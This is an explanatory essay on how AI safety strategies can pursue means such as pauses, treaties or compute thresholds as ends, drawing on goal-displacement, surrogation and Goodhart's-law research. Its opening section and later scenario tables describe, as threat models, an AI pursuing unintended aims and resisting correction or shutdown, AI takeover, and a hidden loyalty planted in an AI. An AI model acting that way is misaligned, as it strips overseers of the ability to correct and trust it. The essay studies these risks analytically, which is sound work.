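# Confusing means with ends in the stated goals of AI safety strategies

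## Means, ends and how one comes to replace the other

AI safety is the field of research and policy that tries to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, up to and including human extinction. Organisations in the field mostly state their strategies as things to do or obtain, such as a legal limit on computing power, a set of tests, a pause in development or a lead over rivals. Hardly anyone wants these for their own sake. A pause, for example, is worth having if it makes survival more likely, and a test is worth running if somebody acts on the result. Sociologists, accounting researchers and economists have described several ways people in other fields came to pursue means like these as ends and neglected their original purpose. It is an open question whether this has happened in AI safety, and the answer may differ between strategies.

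### Frontier models and the fear of catastrophe

A modern AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers, which developers set through training rather than by hand. In training, the program predicts the next piece of a text or attempts a task, and an algorithm scores the attempt and adjusts the numbers slightly towards values that would have scored better. Developers repeat this an enormous number of times, and the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used is the model's training compute. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

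People who fear catastrophe from such models think it could happen in several ways. Someone with bad intentions might use a model to design a biological weapon or break into a power grid. A government or company might use one to take power and never give it back. A third risk, loss of control, is peculiar to AI. Training favours behaviour that scores well, which may differ from the behaviour developers wanted, and developers cannot yet reliably tell what a model's aims are by examining its numbers. A model that pursued something its developers never intended, and was also better than people at planning and persuasion, would have a reason to resist correction, because it could not achieve its aims if someone switched it off. Researchers disagree sharply about how likely any of this is. One can ask whether a strategy serves the end its supporters name without settling that dispute.

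For a patient with a fever, recovery is the end, the drug is a means and the thermometer reading is a proxy. The end state of a strategy is the lasting condition of the world that it is ultimately meant to bring about. A means is something people pursue because they expect it to help them reach that state, and it has no value if it does not help. A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure, as training compute stands in for danger. Means and proxies are easy to confuse because setting a target for a proxy turns it into a means. The target can then be met without serving the end, as when a nurse lowers the reading by cooling the thermometer. A substitution error occurs when people keep pursuing a means, or judge success by it, even though it no longer serves the end for which they chose it.

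### Rules kept for their own sake

The oldest account of the error comes from sociology. In *Social Structure and Anomie*, Merton (1938) separated a society's goals from the procedures it allows for reaching them, and asked what happens when people stress one far more than the other. People who care only about the goal cheat, like a footballer who secretly slugs the other side's star or a poker player who deals himself four aces. When people overemphasize the procedures, activities that began as instruments become "ends in themselves", and people forget the original purpose and stick to the procedure almost obsessively. Merton called this response ritualism, with the bureaucrat as a passing example, and in later work on bureaucracy he described the process behind it as a displacement of goals.

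Merton also proposed a cause, which is that a person who has thoroughly absorbed the rules and finds the goal out of reach may give up the goal and keep the rules. That condition is easy to imagine in AI safety, where nobody can directly observe whether extinction has become less likely, and where a person who despairs of the goal still has procedures to follow. He added in a footnote that ritualists may tell a story about their actions "so that they appear to retain their status as means". If he was right, asking people what a procedure is for will not reveal that they have lost sight of its purpose, because they will have an answer ready. His essay is a classification with illustrations and gives no figures for how often displacement happens.

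### Surrogation

Accounting researchers have run experiments on a narrower confusion. A company that wants to delight its customers will track survey scores, and its managers may begin to act as though the scores were the strategy. Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) named this surrogation in *Lost in Translation* and tested one of its causes. In both of their experiments, managers whose pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim were more inclined to treat the measure as the aim than managers whose pay depended on several measures of it. Their explanation drew on attribute substitution, the idea of psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick that a person who faces a hard question answers an easier one instead, often without noticing. Managers are less prone to this substitution with several measures than with one conspicuous measure, because it is plainer that none of them is the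 aim itself.

A follow-up, *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (Choi, Hecht and Tayler, 2013), found less surrogation among managers who had chosen the strategy themselves. Deliberating about the strategy without choosing it made no detectable difference. If this holds across organisations, the staff most at risk are those who carry out a plan someone else chose.

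It is hard to show that people in such experiments are confused and not just responding to the pay. Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, asked 80 online participants to play the manager of a town's water plant and pick one of nine treatment options. All nine met the official limits, but the ones that saved more money gave lower water quality. Half the participants received a fixed sum and half received a fifth of whatever the plant saved. On the scale of nine options, where a higher number counted as more surrogation, the fixed-pay group averaged 4.56 and the bonus group 6.98. But the bonus made the money-saving options more lucrative, so a participant who understood that the point was safe water could still have chosen one for the money.

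The same doubt applies to Wells Fargo, the best-known case from business. *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* (2019), which Tayler wrote with Michael Harris for the *Harvard Business Review*, describes how the American bank set out to build long relationships with customers and tracked its progress by counting the products each customer held, with a target of eight. Employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent, and in early 2017 applications for the bank's credit cards were down 42% from a year earlier. The article attributes all this to measurement, but it also reports that employees under investigation cited pressure more often than incentives. An employee who forged an account to keep a job may not have mistaken the product count for the customer relationship.

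*Does counting change what counts?* (Chang et al., 2024) provides better evidence that numbers mislead by themselves. In 21 experiments with more than 23,000 participants, people faced trade-offs in hiring, donations or policy, and they leaned towards the option that was better on whichever attribute the researchers had expressed as a number. Chang et al. attribute this to numbers seeming easier to compare. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes a slower version, in which a person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simplified ones, such as step counts or citation rates, and the simplified values take over that person's reasoning. He thinks this happens partly because simplified values make it so easy to justify oneself to others. Any organisation that must justify itself to donors or voters will therefore be drawn to them.

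### Goodhart's law

Measures can also go wrong when nobody confuses them with the goal. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once officials used them for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave this observation its popular form, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) applies it to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models. A benchmark score is informative as long as it correlates with the ability the benchmark was built to detect. Once developers train on data that includes the test questions, or publish only their good results, the score increasingly reflects their efforts to raise it.

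In the mildest form of the problem, a measure overstates how well an option serves the goal but remains useful. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them, and assumes for most of its analysis that ξ is independent of G. Choosing the option with the highest M then selects for both high G and high error. If G and ξ are independent and both follow a bell curve around zero with the same spread, half of any high score is error, on average. Searching through more options widens the gap between the winner's M and its G, but the winner's G also keeps rising.

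The results are worse when the discrepancy between measure and goal is not independent noise. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways the two can diverge, which *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises. The bell-curve case is their regressional variant. In the extremal variant, the measure and the goal diverge at values far from the usual ones. For example, some practice with exam questions helps a pupil learn, but a year of nothing else does not. In the causal variant, the two are correlated, but changing one does not change the other. In the adversarial variant, somebody games the measure on purpose. Bohte and Meier (2000), in *Goal displacement*, studied a case in Texas, where school districts raised their pass rates on standardised exams by liberally exempting certain pupils. Districts with scarce resources and very demanding tasks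 were more likely to do so.

John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, call all such cases proxy failure. They claim that whenever people reward or select on an imperfect proxy, this creates pressure that tends to make the proxy worse. They add that the failure is often partial. A regulator who learns that a proxy has decayed therefore does not yet know whether to discard it. If the regulator notices the decay and finds a better proxy, they have not mistaken the proxy for the goal.

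### What a means is worth

The value of a means, for a given end, is a difference between two probabilities:

value of a means = P(end if the means is achieved) − P(end if it is not)

The value of a means is the difference it causes in the chance of achieving the end. Countries that sign a strict treaty on AI may have been careful already, in which case their better prospects would owe little to the treaty. The value can also be negative, since some means backfire. A campaign for a means only raises the chance of getting it, so if the campaign affects the end in no other way, its contribution to the end is that increase multiplied by the value of the means.

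Suppose the chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe is 80% without any campaign, and a donor can pay for one of two campaigns. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Companies must publish their safety tests | Enforceable treaty on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe if achieved | 80.5% | 89% |
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe if not | 79.5% | 79% |
| Value of the means | 1 point | 10 points |
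| Chance of achieving it, without and with the campaign | 50%, then 90% | 10%, then 20% |
| Contribution of the campaign | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 points | 0.1 × 10 = 1 point |

The treaty campaign does two and a half times as much for the end as the publication campaign, even though it will probably lose and the publication campaign will probably win. A donor who counts victories will therefore pick the wrong one. Ease still matters, because if compulsory publication were worth 3 points instead of 1, its campaign would contribute 1.2 points, more than the treaty campaign. Choosing it at 1 point is a poor use of money, and it becomes a substitution error when the campaigners treat the new rule as the success and stop asking what it does for survival.

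Nobody knows the real probabilities. Most of what one can learn about a strategy comes from asking its supporters where their numbers would come from, and four questions cover the ground:

1. Which end state does the aim serve?
2. By what steps would achieving it bring that end about?
3. What would show that one of the steps has failed?
4. In what circumstances would its supporters drop the aim or lift the measure?

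An answer to the second question is a theory of change. Writing one out tends to lower confidence in a strategy because the chances multiply. If each of four steps has an 80% chance of working, given that the earlier ones worked, the whole chain has a 41% chance. An answer to the fourth question is an exit condition. A measure without one deserves a closer look but isn't necessarily a mistake, since some measures, such as fire codes, are worth keeping for good. A rule may also deserve obedience even where it seems not to serve its end, if the people judging the exception are the ones it restrains.

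### What resembles the error

A placard that reads "Pause AI" has no room for a theory of change, but the person holding it may know exactly what the pause is for. It is fairer to check whether the movement's longer documents answer the four questions and, if they do, to treat the slogan as shorthand.

Other accusations turn out to be disagreements about ends. For example, someone who cares only about human survival may place a high value on a plan to move all frontier development into one closely guarded international laboratory, while someone who fears a permanent world dictatorship as much as human extinction may give the plan a negative value. Each can accuse the other of having lost sight of the goal when their goals are different. They can still have good reasons to work on a means they both value.

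A means may also fail without having replaced the end. A legislature passes a law, companies find a way around it, and the danger remains. The law's supporters were wrong about a step, and the test is what they do when they learn this. If they repair the law or abandon it, they were pursuing the end all along. If they keep reporting the number of companies covered as their achievement, the charge of substitution becomes more plausible. Budgets and measures of success are better evidence here than statements of purpose, given Merton's point about ready rationalisations. Persisting with the law can also be innocent, because supporters may reasonably believe that the setback is temporary. That belief is much easier to check if they wrote down an exit condition beforehand.

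## The end states that AI safety strategies aim at

Writing an exit condition requires first saying what success would look like, and people in AI safety describe success in at least five ways. The least demanding is survival, meaning that AI does not kill everyone. The nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) titled its 2025 governance agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, although the agenda also lists misuse, war and lasting tyranny as outcomes to avoid.

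Lasting human control over AI is a stricter standard than survival, because people could survive but no longer run the world. Anthony Aguirre cites both permanent disempowerment and extinction in his argument against building superhuman general-purpose AI, which the research group Convergence Analysis quotes in an essay on the goals of AI governance. But a dictator with perfectly obedient AI would meet this standard, so some people also want to prevent any small group from using AI to take power permanently. *AI Centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against any single dominant AI project, suggests that the design of the institution governing such a project could be "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history".

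Convergence Analysis aims at existential security, a state in which the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan the future carefully. The most ambitious end is a flourishing future, one close to the best that is feasible. Its main advocate is the philosopher William MacAskill of Forethought, a research organisation. These ends can conflict. For example, a future in which contented digital minds outnumber and outvote humans would count as flourishing on some moral views, but humans would not be in control.

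### Existential security

Convergence Analysis argues for making the risk negligible, rather than managing it year by year as most fields do, because a danger that never goes away will eventually strike. If the chance of catastrophe is 1% every year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a century and about a 0.004% chance of lasting a thousand years.

The answer assumes that the yearly risk does not keep falling. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance of avoiding catastrophe forever is about 82%, even though the risk never reaches zero. Someone who regards safety as permanent work can therefore accept the arithmetic without needing a final secure state, provided the work keeps lowering the risk.

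The standard is also looser than "negligible" suggests. Convergence Analysis asks for an expected time to failure of several hundred or thousands of years. If the yearly risk is constant, an expected time to failure of 500 years means a risk of 0.2% a year, or an 18% chance of catastrophe each century. An expected time of 5,000 years lowers that chance to 2%, a standard that many strategies might fail even if they met the 500-year one.

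Existential security is partly a means too. Convergence Analysis says that it keeps options open for a good future but does not describe one. The essay also warns that reducing existential risk from AI is "an imperfect proxy" for reducing existential risk in general, since advanced AI might help against nuclear war, pandemics or climate change. Of two plans that contain AI equally well, it would prefer the one that delivers AI's benefits sooner. A government that held AI back for a century could be perfectly secure from AI and still fail at the larger goal, because it had no defence against an engineered plague.

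### Theories of victory

A theory of victory, a term Convergence Analysis borrows from warfare, combines an endgame with a strategy for reaching it. The endgame has to be existentially secure without locking humanity into a future it would regret. The strategy has to be plausible, which rules out persuading every AI company to stop immediately and voluntarily. It also has to be actionable, which rules out hoping for an unforeseen technical barrier. The theory should work whether AI advances quickly or slowly and whether making it safe is easy or hard. Hardly any single plan does, so a robust theory will probably specify different endgames and strategies for different situations.

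Convergence Analysis discusses three candidate end states. One is a moratorium, in which countries agree to indefinitely stop developing AI beyond some threshold. If the agreement holds, nobody builds the dangerous systems, and people can lift the ban once they know how to build them safely. But every government has a reason to cheat, because the first to build such a system may gain a decisive advantage. Enforcement would also need international institutions that control access to computing power. If algorithms keep improving, a personal computer might one day run a dangerous system, and a ban that covered only data centres would no longer provide security.

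With an "AI leviathan", whoever first builds very powerful AI, and can control it, uses it to stop anyone else from building a rival, so no agreement is needed. Convergence Analysis compares this with a proposal by Bertrand Russell, who wrote shortly after Hiroshima that America could use its temporary monopoly on the atomic bomb to impose disarmament, and that "if one or two wars were necessary, they would be brief". A leviathan could enforce a moratorium, but only if its builders had already worked out how to control it. Any mistake in its design might be permanent. The writer Samuel Hammond proposes a bounded version that people could still overrule, which would help them correct mistakes, but malicious people could try to take control of it.

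The remaining candidate is defensive acceleration, a term from Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Governments would fund and reward technologies that protect people, such as better cybersecurity and defences against disease, and would delay those that mainly help attackers. The strategy aims at a world in which defence stays permanently ahead of attack. Companies left to seek profit are unlikely to develop the protective technologies first, and it is often hard to tell in advance whether a technology will favour attack or defence. MIRI is pessimistic about the approach because some weapons, especially biological ones, look much easier to make than to defend against.

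Convergence Analysis does not choose between the three theories. It asks organisations to state which one they hold and, where appropriate, to publish it, because groups with incompatible theories may otherwise undermine one another without noticing. It favours measures that help several of the theories, such as raising public awareness of the risk, until one is clearly better.

People who share an end goal can still disagree about strategy without confusing means with ends. *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies* (Martin et al., 2024) compares three routes to a world without existential risk from AI. The route it favors depends on how soon powerful AI arrives and how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make an AI pursue the aims its developers intend. Cooperative development works best when there is plenty of time and alignment is fairly easy. A bid for strategic advantage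 becomes more viable when time is shorter or alignment is moderately hard, particularly if countries will not cooperate, but it creates the most risk of its own. A global moratorium may be necessary if alignment is very hard or time is extremely short, but it is the hardest route to achieve.

Some critics think the exercise is impossible because strategists learn what wins wars by studying what failed in earlier ones, and nobody has any experience of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at everything). They add that the nuclear comparison backfires, because Soviet spies stole secrets from Los Alamos and no American monopoly could have lasted. Defenders reply that Russell's plan relied on coercion, not secrecy, and that the first country with superintelligence might be able to use it to keep spies out.

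That reply answers the point about spies but not the general objection. The lack of precedent is a serious problem for strategies, because nobody can check whether a plan of this kind has ever worked. MIRI points to the Biological Weapons Convention and to the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. But it concedes that the technologies countries have restricted often had modest short-term benefits, whereas AI is likely to be extremely useful right up to the point where it must stop. Endgames are less vulnerable to the objection, because people can describe the condition they want to reach before they know how to reach it. An organisation that declines to describe an endgame still has to act on some guess about it.

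### Nine visions and four scenarios

In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues describe nine "strategic visions", or broad views about how to get through the arrival of powerful AI. The visions differ in how much governments intervene, how centralised AI development is and how the great powers deal with one another. The researchers rate each vision for feasibility and for its effect on three dangers: takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and a small group using AI to concentrate power.

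Delaney and colleagues then ask how desirable particular policy objectives are under each vision, which is more useful to someone choosing what to work on. Better cybersecurity at AI developers is desirable under almost all of the visions, so people can work on it together without agreeing on an end state. A bigger American lead over China looks less valuable under visions that try to preserve an international balance of power, so someone who campaigns for it has taken a side on the end state, perhaps without meaning to. The report acknowledges that its ratings of the visions are subjective, and a vision could avoid all three dangers and still lead to a mediocre future.

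MIRI's agenda covers fewer scenarios and firmly favours one. That scenario begins with an Off Switch, the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Governments would eventually use it to impose a Halt, a moratorium that could last decades, until researchers had justified confidence that they could proceed without catastrophe. In another scenario, the US National Project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Light-Touch resembles the present, with private companies in the lead and little regulation. Under Threat of Sabotage, countries keep AI development slow by threatening to wreck one another's projects.

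| Scenario | End state | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | A long moratorium, with the next stage left open | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | American control over AI worldwide | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | None that MIRI considers stable | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | A stand-off of uncertain stability | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

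The risk ratings are MIRI's own. "Bad lock-in" means that the world gets stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a stable global dictatorship. A commenter on the LessWrong page for MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* complained that it groups catastrophes that humanity would survive with ones that it would not. Another replied that readers can pick out the risks they care about. They can, but the choice of end makes little difference to which scenario ranks first, because MIRI rated its favoured scenario best or joint best in every column. The choice matters more for second place. A reader worried only about loss of control would put Threat of Sabotage second, while one worried only about war would put Light-Touch there.

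The Off Switch is a means to the Halt, and the Halt is a means to a further end that MIRI mostly leaves to the future. MIRI mentions a single collaborative project like CERN, the European physics laboratory, as one way development might resume, and it lists "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of its plan. This is hardly a substitution error, since MIRI says what the moratorium is for and when it should end. The plan is weaker at the earlier step, the Off Switch. MIRI says plans for it do not yet have a concrete goal, and ranks working out a detailed design among its most important research questions.

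The US National Project has an end state, which is part of its appeal to supporters such as the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. To reach it, America would have to stay ahead, prevent theft, avoid war, build a superintelligence that does what its makers intend, and use it to gain stable control over other countries without becoming a tyranny itself. MIRI considers the attempt extremely dangerous. Threat of Sabotage has the awkward requirement that security keep terrorists out but still let rival governments monitor the work and interfere. MIRI hopes that the resulting stand-off could turn into an agreed Off Switch.

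### Surviving or flourishing

MacAskill thinks this literature pays too much attention to avoiding disaster. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), he treats the expected value of the future as a product:

value of the future = S × F

S, for Surviving, is the chance that humanity gets through this century without ending up with a future of roughly zero value. Takeover by an AI that creates nothing worthwhile counts as failing to survive, even if some people live on. F, for Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity survives in this sense, as a share of the value of the best feasible future.

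Suppose S is 80% and F is 10%, which are close to MacAskill's views. Solving the survival problem completely would raise S by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the value of the best feasible future (20% × 10%). Solving the flourishing problem completely would raise F by 90 percentage points, a gain of 72% (80% × 90%), which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating every threat to survival.

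The general ratio is S(1 − F) ÷ F(1 − S), and it exceeds one exactly when S is greater than F. Anyone who thinks catastrophe is likely can therefore reject the conclusion without rejecting the model. With S at 10% and F at 50%, for example, survival is the larger problem by a factor of nine. MIRI regards human extinction as the likely result of the present course, so its disagreement with MacAskill may be mostly about the odds rather than values.

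A large problem is a poor place to spend money if nobody can make progress on it. MacAskill calls this the strongest argument against his view, and he claims only that the two kinds of work are roughly similar in priority. His suggested starting points include preventing concentrations of power, giving advanced AI good, reflective values and a willingness to accept correction, and deciding what rights digital beings should have.

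Another reply is that flourishing can wait, because there will be no future to improve if humanity dies out and plenty of time to improve it if humanity survives. In an exchange on Forethought's newsletter, a defender of the series answered that this "punt till later" argument is "generally overstated", and that lack of urgency matters only if the work will get done later. Waiting is also risky if decisions made during the arrival of superintelligence turn out to be irreversible, an assumption that much of MacAskill's case depends on.

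*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects to a related model in the same series, which treats the value of the future as a product of factors between zero and one. Such a model cannot represent futures that are worse than nothing, such as ones full of suffering. This matters for the choice between the two ends because, if F could fall below zero, raising the chance of survival could make the expected outcome worse. MacAskill says that futures of astronomical suffering deserve serious attention and might even be the top priority on some values, but his series concentrates on making good futures better.

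Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) proposes aiming for viatopia, an intermediate condition from which society can steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. Its provisional list of viatopia's features includes very low catastrophic risk, material abundance, an ability to avoid war, many futures still open, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. The paper offers this instead of a blueprint for the ideal society because, it argues, past utopias look dystopian to later generations and there is no reason to expect today's to age better. It finds solving the most urgent problems one at a time equally unsatisfactory, since the arrival of superintelligence would bring many at once and people would need some way of ranking them.

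Viatopia is existential security with extra requirements, mostly about how people make decisions. It is also harder to recognise, because MacAskill gives no test for whether a society has reached it. For existential security, people could at least argue over the expected time to failure. Almost anything a government already wants to do could be presented as a step towards viatopia.

### One project, judged by three ends

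Some plans would merge all Western work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the consequences of doing so. Whether the merger is a good idea depends heavily on the end it is meant to serve.

A merger could both help and harm the chances of survival. It would end races between Western companies, which can lead them to neglect safety, though regulation might achieve much of this too, and rivals also have reasons to scrutinise one another's systems. Pooling computing power could lengthen the lead over China and leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own projects in response, and politicians who had justified the merger as a way to beat China would find it harder to pause. A single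 project could pay for better security but would attract more determined spies. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would not significantly reduce the risk of AI takeover.

A single Western project would clearly leave power less dispersed. No other Western developer would have the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing, and the rest of the world would probably get less access to advanced AI because nobody would be competing to sell it. It would also be easier to hide a loyalty in the AI, so that it served one person while appearing to serve everyone. The project's founders could include checks and balances, but these would depend on policy, which a powerful project could later ignore. For these reasons, Forethought concludes, with great uncertainty, that centralising is probably bad on balance.

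The figures below are invented, and they are more favorable to the merger on survival than Forethought's assessment is. A future with dispersed power is assumed to be worth 12% of the best feasible one, and a permanent dictatorship 2%.

| | Several projects | One American project | One project run by several democracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 80% | 84% | 83% |
| Chance of avoiding dictatorship, given survival | 90% | 80% | 88% |
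| Chance of survival with dispersed power | 72% | 67% | 73% |
| Expected value, as a share of the best feasible future | 8.8% | 8.4% | 9.0% |

Someone who cares only about survival would choose the American project. Someone who also wants dispersed power, or someone who wants flourishing, would prefer to keep several projects. A permanent dictatorship might have some value, because the dictator could turn out to be fairly decent. If it would be worth more than about 6.5% of the best future, the American project does better than several projects on flourishing, though still worse on dispersed power.

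The last column reflects a different proposal, from Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). In it, MacAskill and Rose Hadshar consider what happens if the first project to build AGI improves it so quickly that the project becomes, in effect, a world government. They argue that this possibility strengthens the case for a project led by several democratic governments under a temporary agreement that they must later renegotiate. Each country's vote would have a fixed weight, so that no member could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. MacAskill told Robert Wiblin in a February 2026 interview that such a coalition would be safer than any single actor.

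MacAskill and Hadshar would give authoritarian countries benefits and assurances but little formal power. They reason that moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases the number with a say a hundred-million-fold, while going from hundreds of millions to all eight billion increases it only about tenfold. This reasoning makes sense if the aim is to have enough variety of moral opinion for a good future. But the plan would leave most of the human race without a say, which is a problem for anyone who wants power dispersed for its own sake.

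## Compute thresholds in law

The laws that single out frontier models aim for less than any of these end states. New York's, for example, concerns incidents in which a model helps to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than a billion dollars of damage. Nobody can list in advance the models capable of that, so New York, California and the European Union pick them out by training compute. A developer takes on extra legal duties if it trains a model with more than a fixed number of operations, which policy researchers call a compute threshold.

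### Why lawmakers count operations

Computing hardware is easy to count. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that chips are physical objects from a supply chain with several bottlenecks, while most other inputs to an AI model, such as the skill of its researchers, are much harder to quantify.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) lists further advantages of these thresholds. A company has to budget chips and money before a training run, so it knows roughly how much compute the run will take, and regulators can require precautions against theft while training is still under way. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without seeing the model's design. Evading a threshold is difficult because using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. A high threshold also spares universities and small firms, because reaching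 it is expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments.

Compute thresholds are meant to work in three steps. The threshold identifies the models most likely to be dangerous, developers or outside testers examine those models closely, and somebody uses the findings to fix or withhold a dangerous one. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes thresholds as a way to pre-select models for evaluations, reporting and incident monitoring.

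Using compute to identify risky models depends on a chain of correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, meaning its error in predicting text. (Some people now propose to cap loss directly.) Lower loss tends to bring more capabilities, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it or it pursues the wrong aims. Heim and Koessler concede that every link is imperfect, which makes compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Suppose each link has a correlation of 0.8 and each quantity depends only on the one before it. The correlation between compute and risk is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in risk.

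### Estimating a model's compute

A standard rule of thumb gives a model's training compute from two numbers:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and a token is a word or part of a word. To process one token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which makes two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

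6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, lists the same figure. That is nearly four times the European threshold of 10^25 but well under the American thresholds of 10^26. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train the model on about 41 trillion tokens. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, a run the size of Llama's would occupy 20,000 chips for ten weeks. Chips rarely run at full speed, so the run would take longer in practice, and it would be hard to hide from whoever owns the chips.

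The rule of thumb leaves out the compute used to run the model after training. Running it takes about two operations per parameter per token, so processing 47 trillion tokens for users takes as much compute as Meta used to train Llama. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none attaches any obligation to this later use.

### The thresholds and their status

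Heim and Koessler describe the duties under the federal order and the EU Act. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives the European dates, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the two state laws.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
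| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 | Notify the government, share safety test results and security measures | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Much the same, with a shorter deadline for most incident reports | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

In both states, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. A bill in the US House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), would write the same 10^26 definition into federal law.

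### Where the proxy slips

Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. If, for illustration, the amount needed halved every year, a dangerous ability that once required 10^26 FLOP would require 10^25 a little over three years later. A legal threshold that stayed at 10^26 FLOP would not cover new models that reached this ability with less compute.

Some models already perform as well as models trained with more compute. Many companies do not disclose how much compute they use, so Epoch AI estimates it from benchmark scores, and it checked this method on models whose compute it knew. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train but scored like a model trained with 2 × 10^25. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10^24 and scored like one trained with 1.5 × 10^25. Both were below the European threshold of 10^25, but their scores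 suggested they were above it. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so these two results could be partly noise. But Epoch AI also thinks that OpenAI's small reasoning models, o3-mini and o4-mini, probably fell below 10^25, and in mid-2025 it found that the makers of some image generators near the top of the leaderboards were unlikely to have used that much compute.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, can produce similar abilities with less compute. The stronger model needs only one large training run, and the small models trained on its outputs can stay under the threshold.

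Developers also improve models after the main training run, through fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore the compute this takes because it was usually about 1% of the total. But they also reported that such enhancements can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. A model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP of initial training would still be under the European threshold after 1% more, but could perform like one trained with between 4.5 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26 FLOP. The EU, California and New York all count the later training anyway. Counting it looks wiser now than it did in 2024 because reinforcement learning has become more important, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes when it presents pre-training compute as an example of "how a proxy can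 go wrong".

Compute used to run a model is harder to bring under a threshold. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that enough of this could make a model below a threshold as capable as models above it. The paper adds that many of the techniques stop helping after a point. It suggests keeping 10^26 for ordinary models and setting a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to benefit from long reasoning. That would bring many more models under the law. Adding the compute used to run a model to the total would be worse, because it depends on what each user asks and nobody knows it before release.

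### How many models cross

As of April 2025, about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP and two exceeded 10^26, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). Epoch AI's list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models at or above 10^25 and another 22 that Epoch could not rule out. Epoch rates only nine of the 33 estimates as high-precision. A regulator who can demand records may be able to verify compute easily, but outsiders often have to guess.

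Forecasts for later years rise steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with a plausible range of 10 to 80, and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably exceed the European threshold within months.

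A fixed threshold can therefore become too high and too low at the same time. Efficient small models fall below it, while a growing number of ordinary models that have fallen well behind the frontier exceed it and take up regulators' time. Heim and Koessler accept that there are reasons to move a threshold in either direction. Lowering it covers more of the efficient models but also more of the ordinary ones.

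### Filter or definition of danger

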